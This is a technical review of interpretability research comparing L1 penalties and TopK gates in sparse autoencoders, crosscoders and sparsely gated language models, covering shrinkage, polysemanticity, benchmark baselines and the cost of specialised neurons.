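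Whether this counts against sparsity depends on when the merged latent fires. If it fires when either "female" or "monarch" is present, it is polysemantic, but if it fires only when both are present, it could be a latent for queens. Earlier work attributed such problems either to the sparsity limit or to the pressure to reduce reconstruction error. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* concludes that the two together cause them.

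### Overlaps left over from initialisation

A neuron can also come to represent several features by accident. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), in which Lecomte and colleagues studied models with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random initial weights can still draw several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a sparsity penalty can then keep them there. An L1 penalty could therefore preserve some of the polysemanticity that researchers hope it will remove.

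This can happen in an autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode its input and to reconstruct it. If a feature of strength 1 has weight w on an otherwise unused neuron, the neuron's activation is w and it contributes w² to the reconstructed feature. Suppose training has put features A and B on neuron 1 and left neuron 2 unused. Moving B to neuron 2 would stop the two features from interfering, but B's weight there has to start small. At w = 0.01, the improvement in reconstruction is proportional to 0.0001, while the L1 penalty is proportional to 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes w back to zero, even though moving B completely would lower the total loss unless λ is large. Without the penalty, w would grow from any small positive value.

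Accidental overlaps could be common. If each of 1,000 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, 63% of the features would share a neuron with another feature. With 10,000 neurons, about 10% would, and with 100,000, about 1%. These are probably overestimates, because the task loss also pushes features apart while they are settling, but they suggest that having enough neurons for every feature to get its own doesn't guarantee that each one will.

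According to the survey, Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. These results don't show how much of the polysemanticity in a large language model has this cause. Introducing the constraint gradually, as Anthropic's team does with λ and Takahashi and colleagues do with their gate, may give features time to separate first, but neither schedule was a test of this idea.

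### Features hidden in small activations

A year before *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers had published what looked like a success for the architectural approach. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / [exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …]

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). The function also weakens patterns that spread over many neurons. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This competition is softer than a TopK gate's because the suppressed values are small instead of exactly zero.

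In randomised, blinded tests, a change in architecture raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The change made neurons look more interpretable, but a quick explanation can miss a neuron's weaker responses, and these are early results on 2022 models.

The difficulty lay in the performance cost. On its own, the new function reduced a model's performance to that of an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and larger models suffered more. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm after it, an operation that subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. However, LayerNorm also restores the strength of weak patterns:

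| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1.96, 1.96, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The researchers examined the activations before LayerNorm, where the second pattern looks faint, but the rest of the network receives both patterns at the same strength. LayerNorm cancels the denominator of SoLU, so the model would behave identically with xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) as its activation function, even though its activations would look quite different.

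Elhage and colleagues came to believe that at least part of the recovered performance came from superposition in these small activations. The architecture may have made some features easier to find and others harder. They still considered the architecture a net gain because they could understand more of the neurons.

A TopK gate blocks this route because no later operation can recover a value the gate has set to zero. An L1 penalty blocks it less completely because a feature can remain as a small positive activation that later weights amplify. With either method, the share of neurons that look interpretable is weak evidence about features represented elsewhere, such as in combinations of active neurons.

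### Ordinary neurons may already be enough

Sceptics can also argue that a sparsity constraint is unnecessary. Arora and colleagues reproduced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such constraint, with about 200 ordinary neurons. They replaced the activation of each neuron outside this set with its average and checked that the model still preferred the correct verb. Then they replaced the activations of the 200 neurons instead and checked that the preference disappeared. The neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

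They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic method found 257 neurons important to that question. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for concepts such as Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

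These results weaken the claim that researchers need special architectures or autoencoders to find small sets of units with understandable effects. They give less support to the idea that individual neurons are easy to interpret. The 23 neurons were a favourable selection from the 257, and Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. The "Austin" group includes a neuron described as "words ending in 'un'", and the Dallas group includes one that responds mainly to Houston. A group can have the expected effect even if its members also respond to other things. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

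Other evidence suggests that ordinary neurons serve several purposes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that responded most strongly to each of the two classes in a set of film reviews, and found that the two selections overlapped by more than 60%. This is only weak evidence of polysemanticity, because some overlap is likely when both classes are film reviews.

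Arora and colleagues ask that new sparse dictionary methods include a comparison with ordinary MLP neurons. The same standard makes sense for language models trained with a limit on neuron activity. Their neurons have to be easier to interpret than those of a similar model trained without the limit, by enough to justify any loss in capability.

### Sparse weights as an alternative

A limit on activity controls how many neurons fire, but not how many input and output connections each neuron has. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues proposed limiting those connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. A neuron with so few connections is less able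 to combine unrelated features.

To test this, they reduced each model to the smallest part that could still perform a simple coding task, repeating this for 20 tasks. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The circuit that chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head passes that information to the end of the string. Removing these nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task.

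The main drawback of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the capability of leading models. The circuits for more complex tasks also contain polysemantic nodes. Even a node with a clear meaning can be hard to explain, because how strongly it is active matters as well as whether it is active. In one circuit, for example, the size of a single value represents how deeply a list is nested.

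Gao and colleagues combined sparse weights with a gate that kept the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. A moderate limit on activations improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but a stricter one made it worse. Sparse weights also let the models have more active units before their features became polysemantic. This suggests that part of the benefit researchers seek from very low activity could come from limiting connections. In Ferrao and colleagues' self-ablating transformers, neurons became more specialised while total activation rose, which also suggests that specialisation doesn't depend on low activity alone.

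### What random baselines score

The tests used to support claims that sparse units are interpretable may be too easy to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions. (Three of them also wrote *Sparse Transformer*, which argues for TopK gating.) One baseline kept the encoder vectors, which determine when latents fire, at their random starting values, and another did the same with the decoder vectors. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each decoder vector move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

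The AutoInterp test used 200 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 passages that activated it strongly. A second language model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Half of the new passages activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90, and the best baseline scored 0.87.

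The table shows other tests on BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection measures how well a single latent identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

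| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the results don't show that training achieves nothing, because no single baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every test. The main comparisons use the soft-frozen decoder as the baseline for causal editing and the fully frozen decoder for concept detection.

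The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its restriction allows a unit vector that is the sum of 0.8 times its random starting direction and 0.6 times the direction of a real feature, when the two directions are at right angles. This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

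The soft-frozen autoencoder has a fully trained encoder. AutoInterp tests only whether a description predicts when a latent fires, which the encoder controls, so this baseline's high score is not very surprising. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The test can therefore detect random firing patterns, but it provides much less evidence about whether a latent's effect on the model matches its description.

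Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design recovered almost none, even though they explained about two-thirds of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter limit left less room for alternative solutions. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again scored close to the trained one. An autoencoder can therefore have sparse activity and reconstruct its input accurately even when its units don't correspond to the underlying features, and the rare features that most need their own units are the most likely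 to be missed.

Tests can also make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may differ in meaning but share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and loans would appear to respond to two unrelated concepts, when it may only be detecting the word. A network with more such neurons would score worse for polysemanticity even if each neuron had a simple explanation. Comparing a sparse model with an ordinary one avoids this problem only if both have a similar share of these neurons, and a strict limit on activity could change that share.

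## Does shrinkage explain why L1 does worse in sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders give the cleanest comparison between L1 and TopK because both methods reconstruct the same activation vectors from the same fixed language model. Two language models trained under different constraints would each learn their own features, so if one had more readable neurons, the cause could be the features rather than the constraint.

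Researchers can also hold almost everything else constant. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on the same data in the same order. They aimed for six L0 values, from 20 to 640, for each design, though the L1 autoencoders sometimes only came close to these targets.

### The refitting test

Gao and colleagues claim that TopK does better than L1, partly because of shrinkage. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and five-sixths of the way through models in the GPT-4 family. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed the activations better than L1 at the same L0. At 128 active latents, adding latents to the dictionary lowered TopK's error faster than L1's, so the gap widened with scale.

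If shrinkage fully explained L1's disadvantage, restoring the activations to their proper strength would remove it. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the decoder and the set of latents that fired on each input. They then adjusted the strengths of those latents, keeping them positive, to minimise the reconstruction error.

In the earlier example with four independent units, L1 turned activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 into 4, 2, 0 and 0. Refitting restores the 5 and the 3, which lowers the squared error from 3.25 to 1.25, the same as TopK's. But L1 also turned 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 into four zeros, and refitting can't help there because no unit is active.

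Refitting raised the L1 activations on average but not the TopK ones, as expected if L1 causes shrinkage. It improved reconstruction for both methods but closed only part of the gap between them. So the L1 autoencoders in these language models must also have activated a worse set of latents, learned worse decoder directions, or both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had similarly pointed out that rescaling the shrunken activations doesn't fix poor encoder and decoder directions, which an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty may have learned. They report evidence that this happens in practice.

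Two other results from Gao and colleagues are harder to interpret. Gated autoencoders, which apply the L1 penalty only to the decision about whether a latent fires, did about as well as TopK at 32,768 latents. Protecting activation strengths from the penalty seems to close most of the gap with TopK. But a Gated autoencoder's decoder also trains on full-strength activations, so it may learn better directions too. Gao and colleagues also found that it was sometimes better to train with a weak L1 penalty and cut the number of active latents afterwards than to train with a strong one. A weak penalty causes less shrinkage but also interferes less with everything else the autoencoder learns.

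### Repeating the test where the features are known

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, published by an independent researcher in July 2026, repeated the comparison on a toy model with known features. The model had to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time. It dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. The study then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's hidden activations, using three random seeds per setting. It counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder vector had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with it.

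| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

In each pair, TopK reconstructed the activations more accurately with fewer active latents. The refitting test used the first pair. Refitting cut the L1 autoencoder's error by 91.2% and raised its activations by 22.5% on average. It also cut the TopK autoencoder's error by 64.8%, even though the TopK activations barely changed on average (−0.05%).

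The audit reports that refitting closed 91% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap. This means that autoencoder's own error fell by 91%, not that the difference between L1 and TopK did. Refitting helps any autoencoder, as the TopK result shows, because a single-layer encoder estimates strengths imprecisely even without a penalty. The evidence for shrinkage is instead that the L1 corrections went mostly in one direction.

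Applying both percentages to the errors in the table gives errors after refitting of about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. These estimates are rough because the refitting used a single batch on which L1 had slightly more active latents. But they suggest that inaccurate strengths account for L1's entire disadvantage in reconstruction in the toy model, a stronger result than Gao and colleagues found in language models. L1 may have the lower error after refitting because it can activate more latents on inputs that contain more features.

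Inaccurate activation strengths don't explain the difference in recovery, because refitting them doesn't change the decoder vectors. The L1 autoencoder would still recover only 77% of the features, so the penalty must have affected which directions the decoder learned. But the difference is only about five features, and the L1 recovery rate had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across seeds.

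The lower rows are weak evidence about which method is better. In 8 dimensions, 128 random directions would pass the 0.9 test for about 11% of features by chance, the same share that TopK recovered at k = 13. When the audit later retrained that autoencoder with stricter controls on the order of calculations, it recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%), so the result is too sensitive to that order to support a conclusion.

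The audit mainly tested whether a recovered feature has a working latent. It presented each feature alone, checked whether the matching latent fired, and set that latent to zero to see what changed. The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features had a latent with no effect, but that figure comes from 17 of 22 best matches at k = 13, most of which hadn't reached the threshold for recovery. In the retrained autoencoders, the matching latent never fired for 3 of the 18 recovered features at k = 13 and 2 of the 22 at k = 4.

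Nearly perfect matches failed in this way because the toy model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The autoencoder learned one latent for each pair, with a decoder vector along the same line as both features, but the latent fires only for the feature on its positive side. Forcing the latent to a negative value still made the other feature appear in the output, so the latent could control that feature but not detect it. In the toy model, the audit ran these tests only on TopK autoencoders. An L1 autoencoder with a ReLU also blocks negative values and should have the same problem, so the results don't show that TopK has an advantage in causal effect.

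### Does better reconstruction mean more interpretable latents?

Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't show that latents are interpretable. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both give the example of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, which could dedicate one to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, but the latents would explain nothing.

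SAEBench therefore scores autoencoders on eight measures. On the autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, the L1 design did worst at preserving the model's predictions. It also trailed every other design on four tests of whether latents separate concepts:

- *Feature absorption* checks whether a latent that seems to detect words starting with S fails on some of them because a more specific latent has taken over.
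- *RAVEL* changes one fact about a city or a person by editing latents, and checks that other facts stay the same.
- *Spurious correlation removal* takes a classifier that has learned both profession and gender, zeroes a few latents related to gender, and measures how much better the classifier identifies profession.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

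Absorption is a failure to select the right latents, so larger activations wouldn't fix it. But shrinkage could directly lower the scores on the last two tests, in which Karvonen and colleagues zero latents and then add back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error. If a feature has strength 1 and its latent's activation is only 0.8, zeroing the latent removes 0.8 and the error term restores the other 0.2. The latent would then appear to capture the concept incompletely even if it fired on exactly the right inputs. Karvonen and colleagues didn't refit the activations before running the tests, so it isn't clear how much of L1's deficit comes from shrinkage.

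L1 did better on the remaining measures. It matched the other designs at removing knowledge of a subject from the model. With over 200 active latents, it was the best at having a single latent that identifies a given concept, although scores on that test fell within a narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues don't list L1 as trailing on the third measure, automated interpretability (the AutoInterp test), and they note that such tests often fail to distinguish between designs. But they cite notes from Anthropic's interpretability team in which most newer designs scored about the same as one another and above the standard L1 design.

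Better reconstruction didn't reliably predict better scores on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in a hierarchy, reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders but were the best at separating concepts. So TopK's lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that its latents are easier to understand. The concept separation tests are better evidence, though the reservation about shrinkage still applies.

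### When shrinkage misleads the reader

A crosscoder is an autoencoder that describes two models at once. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to find what changes when a developer turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model has near-zero length, the latent appears to represent something only the chat model has.

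Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both had an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, far more than the BatchTopK one. Most of these L1 latents represented something the base model also had.

The L1 penalty can produce these errors in two ways. Its penalty on each latent is

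λ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the latent's activation and the d's are its two decoder vectors. Suppose a concept always has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ = 1. As in the one-neuron case, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each, which leaves 2.5 and 0. The base model's weak version of the concept disappears, and the latent looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

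The other error, latent decoupling, doesn't involve shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1). A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same inputs incur the same total penalty, λ + λ. L1 therefore doesn't discourage the split version, which makes a shared concept look like two different ones. A TopK or BatchTopK limit does discourage it, because the split version uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in the L1 crosscoder, with decoder vectors that pointed in exactly the same direction.

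To identify the misleading latents, the researchers measured how well each apparently chat-only latent explained two parts of the base model's activations. The first was the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage would show up. The second was the part other latents had reconstructed, where decoupling would show up. Both problems were common in the L1 crosscoder and almost absent from the BatchTopK one.

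The L1 crosscoder still captured as much of the difference between the two models as the other crosscoder did. Minder and colleagues added the effects of all of each crosscoder's latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. With either crosscoder, this brought the predictions 59% closer to the chat model's own over full responses and 78% closer over the first nine tokens measured.

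In the BatchTopK crosscoder, researchers could tell which latents mattered from a ranking of how specific each one looked to the chat model. The top half of the selected latents removed 50% of the early difference, and the bottom half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking was useless until the researchers corrected for the two errors, after which it worked nearly as well.

A language model judge also rated the L1 latents most affected by the errors as harder to interpret, while those least affected were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents. This suggests that L1 makes only some latents harder to interpret. The main experiment covers one middle layer of one small model, although Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family.

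### Choosing the wrong k

All these comparisons test the methods at a fixed L0. The choice of L0 may matter as much as the choice of method, and with a TopK gate it is entirely up to the researcher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features, which mix several real ones.

A small calculation shows how a limit that is too low can do this. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and half the inputs that contain A also contain B. The autoencoder has a latent for each feature, but k = 1. If both latents point exactly at their features, the gate discards one of them when A and B occur together, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error over inputs that contain A is then 0.5. If A's latent tilts about 32 degrees towards B, the error on A alone rises from 0 to 0.28, but the error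 on the two together falls to 0.11, so the average is only 0.19. Training therefore favours a latent for A that contains some of B. With k = 2, the pure latents reconstruct every input exactly, so tilting has no benefit.

If the limit is set higher than the number of features on an input, TopK can split one feature between several latents without raising the loss. L1 penalises this split because it increases the sum of the activations. For example, two latents that point 30 degrees to either side of A can together reproduce it, but their activations sum to 1.15 instead of 1. This might help to explain why L1 was the best design in SAEBench at matching single latents to concepts when L0 was above 200. However, the toy model offers little support for this explanation, since L1 recovered hardly more features than TopK at high L0.

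Researchers can't use reconstruction error to detect that k is too high, because the error keeps falling as k rises. In the audit, the error was about 34 times lower at k = 13 than at k = 4, even though the autoencoder had already recovered every feature at k = 4.

Interpretability can move in the opposite direction. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on the language model Qwen3-8B at five values of k. They counted a latent as interpretable if a language model could describe it and then use the description to predict at least half of a set of new cases correctly. They also measured how accurately the best single latent identified a known concept.

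| k | Interpretable latents | Accuracy of the best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.0% | 65.3% |
| 20 | 39.5% | 69.5% |
| 40 | 35.0% | 67.8% |
| 80 | 35.0% | 73.1% |
| 160 | 18.0% | 69.3% |

The share of interpretable latents fell by about two-thirds between k = 10 and k = 160. Each figure comes from 200 latents, with a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall decline is far larger than sampling error would explain. A second version of the autoencoder, which scores latents mainly by direction, showed the same decline. The absolute rates are less reliable, because the standard autoencoder at k = 80 scored only 20.1% after ten times as much training, on a larger sample.

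The best k differs between the two columns. A latent that responds to something narrow can be easy to describe without matching a concept the researcher was looking for. Gao and colleagues also found that lowering k made latents easier to describe with short token patterns but worse at matching known concepts. In SAEBench, fewer active latents often improved automated interpretability scores, while scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were better with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which is consistent with the argument of *Sparse but Wrong*. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

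An L1 autoencoder's λ can also be too large or too small. But L1 and BatchTopK let the number of active latents vary between inputs, whereas TopK fixes it at k, and no single k is right for every input.

### What carries over to training a whole model

Gao and colleagues put reconstructed activations back into a language model whose later layers had been trained on full-strength activations and had no chance to adapt to weaker ones. When a language model is trained with an L1 penalty from the start, its later layers learn from the shrunken activations, and the neurons' value vectors can grow to make up for some of the shrinkage. The part of L1's disadvantage that refitting removes should therefore matter much less in such a model.

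The rest of the disadvantage is more likely to carry over. If the penalty sets a weak but useful activation to zero, no later layer can recover it from that neuron. L1 would also still penalise one neuron with an activation of 2 and two duplicate neurons with activations of 1 equally, whereas a TopK gate would favour the single neuron whenever the limit on active neurons is tight.

Some indirect evidence suggests that these other errors are what hurt a model's predictions. Many language models normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, which discards the vector's overall length. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activation vectors between random tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped only the lengths. A reconstruction whose only error is being too short should therefore do little harm. Yet Gao and colleagues found that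 TopK's advantage was larger in the model's predictions than in squared error. The two studies used different models, and shrinkage also affects direction, because subtracting a constant removes a larger share of weak activations than of strong ones. Still, the results suggest that L1's problem is largely which features it keeps and in what proportions.

The idea of a wrong k transfers least well from autoencoders to language models trained with a TopK gate. An autoencoder describes features that a language model has already learned, so the number of features in each input doesn't depend on the k the researcher picks. A language model trained with a TopK gate can change its features to suit k. If k is too low, the model can merge features, as an autoencoder does, but it can also drop some features and predict less accurately, or spread the computation over more layers.

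## Do neurons specialise in language models trained with a hard limit, and at what cost?

Three groups of researchers have trained language models from scratch under a TopK limit, then measured how specialised the units became and how well the models still predicted text. They put the gate in different places and measured specialisation differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Each group compared its gated models with ordinary ones, which helps to establish what a hard limit does. None trained a model with an L1 penalty, so the results don't show whether one would have done as well.

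### Eight active neurons in a model of children's stories

Korznikov and colleagues ran the most controlled of the three studies. They trained 35 five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The residual stream had 256 dimensions, and the MLP layers were between 1 and 64 times as wide. At each of seven widths, they trained one model without a gate and four with K set to 8, 16, 32 or 64. All the models used the same random seed and the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. This makes the models easier to compare, but each setting was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between seeds.

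They closely studied one model with 8,192 neurons per layer, at most 8 of them active at once. They ran the AutoInterp test on 100 of its neurons, chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron, then used the description to sort 20 new examples. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
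| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Gated, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The gated model scored 43% higher than the dense model with equal loss. It scored 0.366 above chance, about three and a half times the dense model's margin of 0.105. The dense model with 8,192 neurons also improved a little, so about a quarter of the gain seems to come from width and the rest from the gate.

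Some of that gain could come from the gate silencing weak activations rather than from training changing what the neurons respond to most. In a dense model, the test counts a neuron's weak activations as active examples, but in a gated model most of them are removed. A useful control would have been to apply the same gate to the trained dense model of equal width and rescore its neurons. But rare firing alone probably doesn't explain a score of 0.866. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, latents with random encoder vectors also fired under a strict limit, and only about 30% of them scored above 0.7.

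Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a specific pattern for each. One fires on planning verbs such as "brainstorm", one on "lesson" in statements of a story's moral, and one on "from" in phrases like "tired from playing". The patterns are less specific at low activations. A neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise in a story. At a tenth of its peak activation, it also fires on "that", "it" and "in", mostly where no surprise follows. The AutoInterp test would rarely catch this because it sampled active examples in proportion to their activation strength.

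The neurons' firing rates also varied widely. One of the 20 fired on 182 tokens of the test text and another on 11,405, or 63 times as many, although their layers have the same K and width.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

A neuron can have a clear description without mattering to the model's predictions, so Korznikov and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. This probability stayed at 95% of its original value when they switched off all but 11 of the MLP neurons, and fell to 20% of it when they switched off only those 11.

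This set of neurons is fairly easy to follow. Some neurons in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to", and others in the first two layers respond to a named character and to hunger. Neurons in later layers promote verbs and the word "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

Of the 16 prompts tested, 15 reached the 95% level within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range of 3 to 49. Sometimes other neurons can produce the same prediction without this small set. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability, but switching them off still left 91%.

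Korznikov and colleagues extracted no circuits from their dense models, so it is hard to judge how impressive a median of 12 is. The gate allows at most 40 active neurons at any position, 8 in each of five layers, which makes small circuits likely whatever the neurons respond to. The readable roles of the 11 neurons in the "eat" circuit are better evidence of specialisation than the circuit's size.

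### What the width–sparsity law predicts

The 35 models also show how width and K affect prediction. With M as the width of the MLP layer divided by that of the residual stream, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.032. To cancel this 3.2% increase, the width has to grow by a factor w for which

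w^0.038 = 8^0.015

so w = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

A layer with about 3,600 neurons and K = 64 should therefore predict as well as one with 8,192 neurons and K = 8, which is about 2.3 times as wide. The two exponents are uncertain, and at the extremes of their 95% intervals this factor could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 3.0.

This understates how many extra neurons a sparse model needs to match a dense one, because it compares two models that are already sparse. The main gated model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss, which had 1,024. The formula gives a similar factor, 128^(0.015/0.038) or about 6.8, if the dense model is treated as having K = 1,024. The dense model's M of 4 is also the usual width in ordinary transformers, so a factor of 8 is closer to the increase a developer would need.

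Having eight times as many neurons raises the total number of MLP weights from 2.6 million to about 21 million. Computation would grow to about four times the dense layer's arithmetic even if the MLP skipped every inactive value vector, because all 8,192 activations must be computed before the gate can rank them. Korznikov and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts models, which widen their MLP layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. But those models choose neurons in blocks, and nobody has shown that such neurons would specialise as well as neurons that compete individually.

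The formula's errors are also large compared with the effect of K. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. The 0.025 difference is more than half of the 0.044 increase that the formula attributes to cutting K from 64 to 8 at the same width. One model isn't enough to tell whether the formula systematically underestimates how much a low K raises the loss, but the error is in that direction.

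Dead neurons also limit how far extra width can make up for sparsity. At K = 8, so many neurons died in the widest layers that doubling the width from 8,192 added only about 60% more working neurons. At K = 16, 15.7% of the neurons in the widest layers were dead. Better remedies for dead neurons might raise this limit.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

One explanation of polysemanticity is that a dense layer approximates a much wider sparse one, with each dense neuron standing in for several sparse ones. Korznikov and colleagues could test this directly because they had a wide sparse layer. They trained an ungated layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of their main model's middle layer, which it did with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

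When a given sparse neuron fired, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average dense-neuron activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what drove a typical dense neuron. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The weights of dense neurons resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

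The figure of 150 probably overstates the number of separate meanings. Up to seven other sparse neurons fire alongside any given one, so a dense neuron that stands in for one of them also appears to stand in for the rest. Sparse neurons that often fired together did overlap more in the dense layer.

The dense layer also learned to imitate a sparse one rather than to predict text. The experiment shows that compressing sparse neurons into a narrower layer makes them share neurons in that layer, which supports the recommendation to build wide layers. It doesn't establish that ordinary language models acquire polysemantic neurons in the same way.

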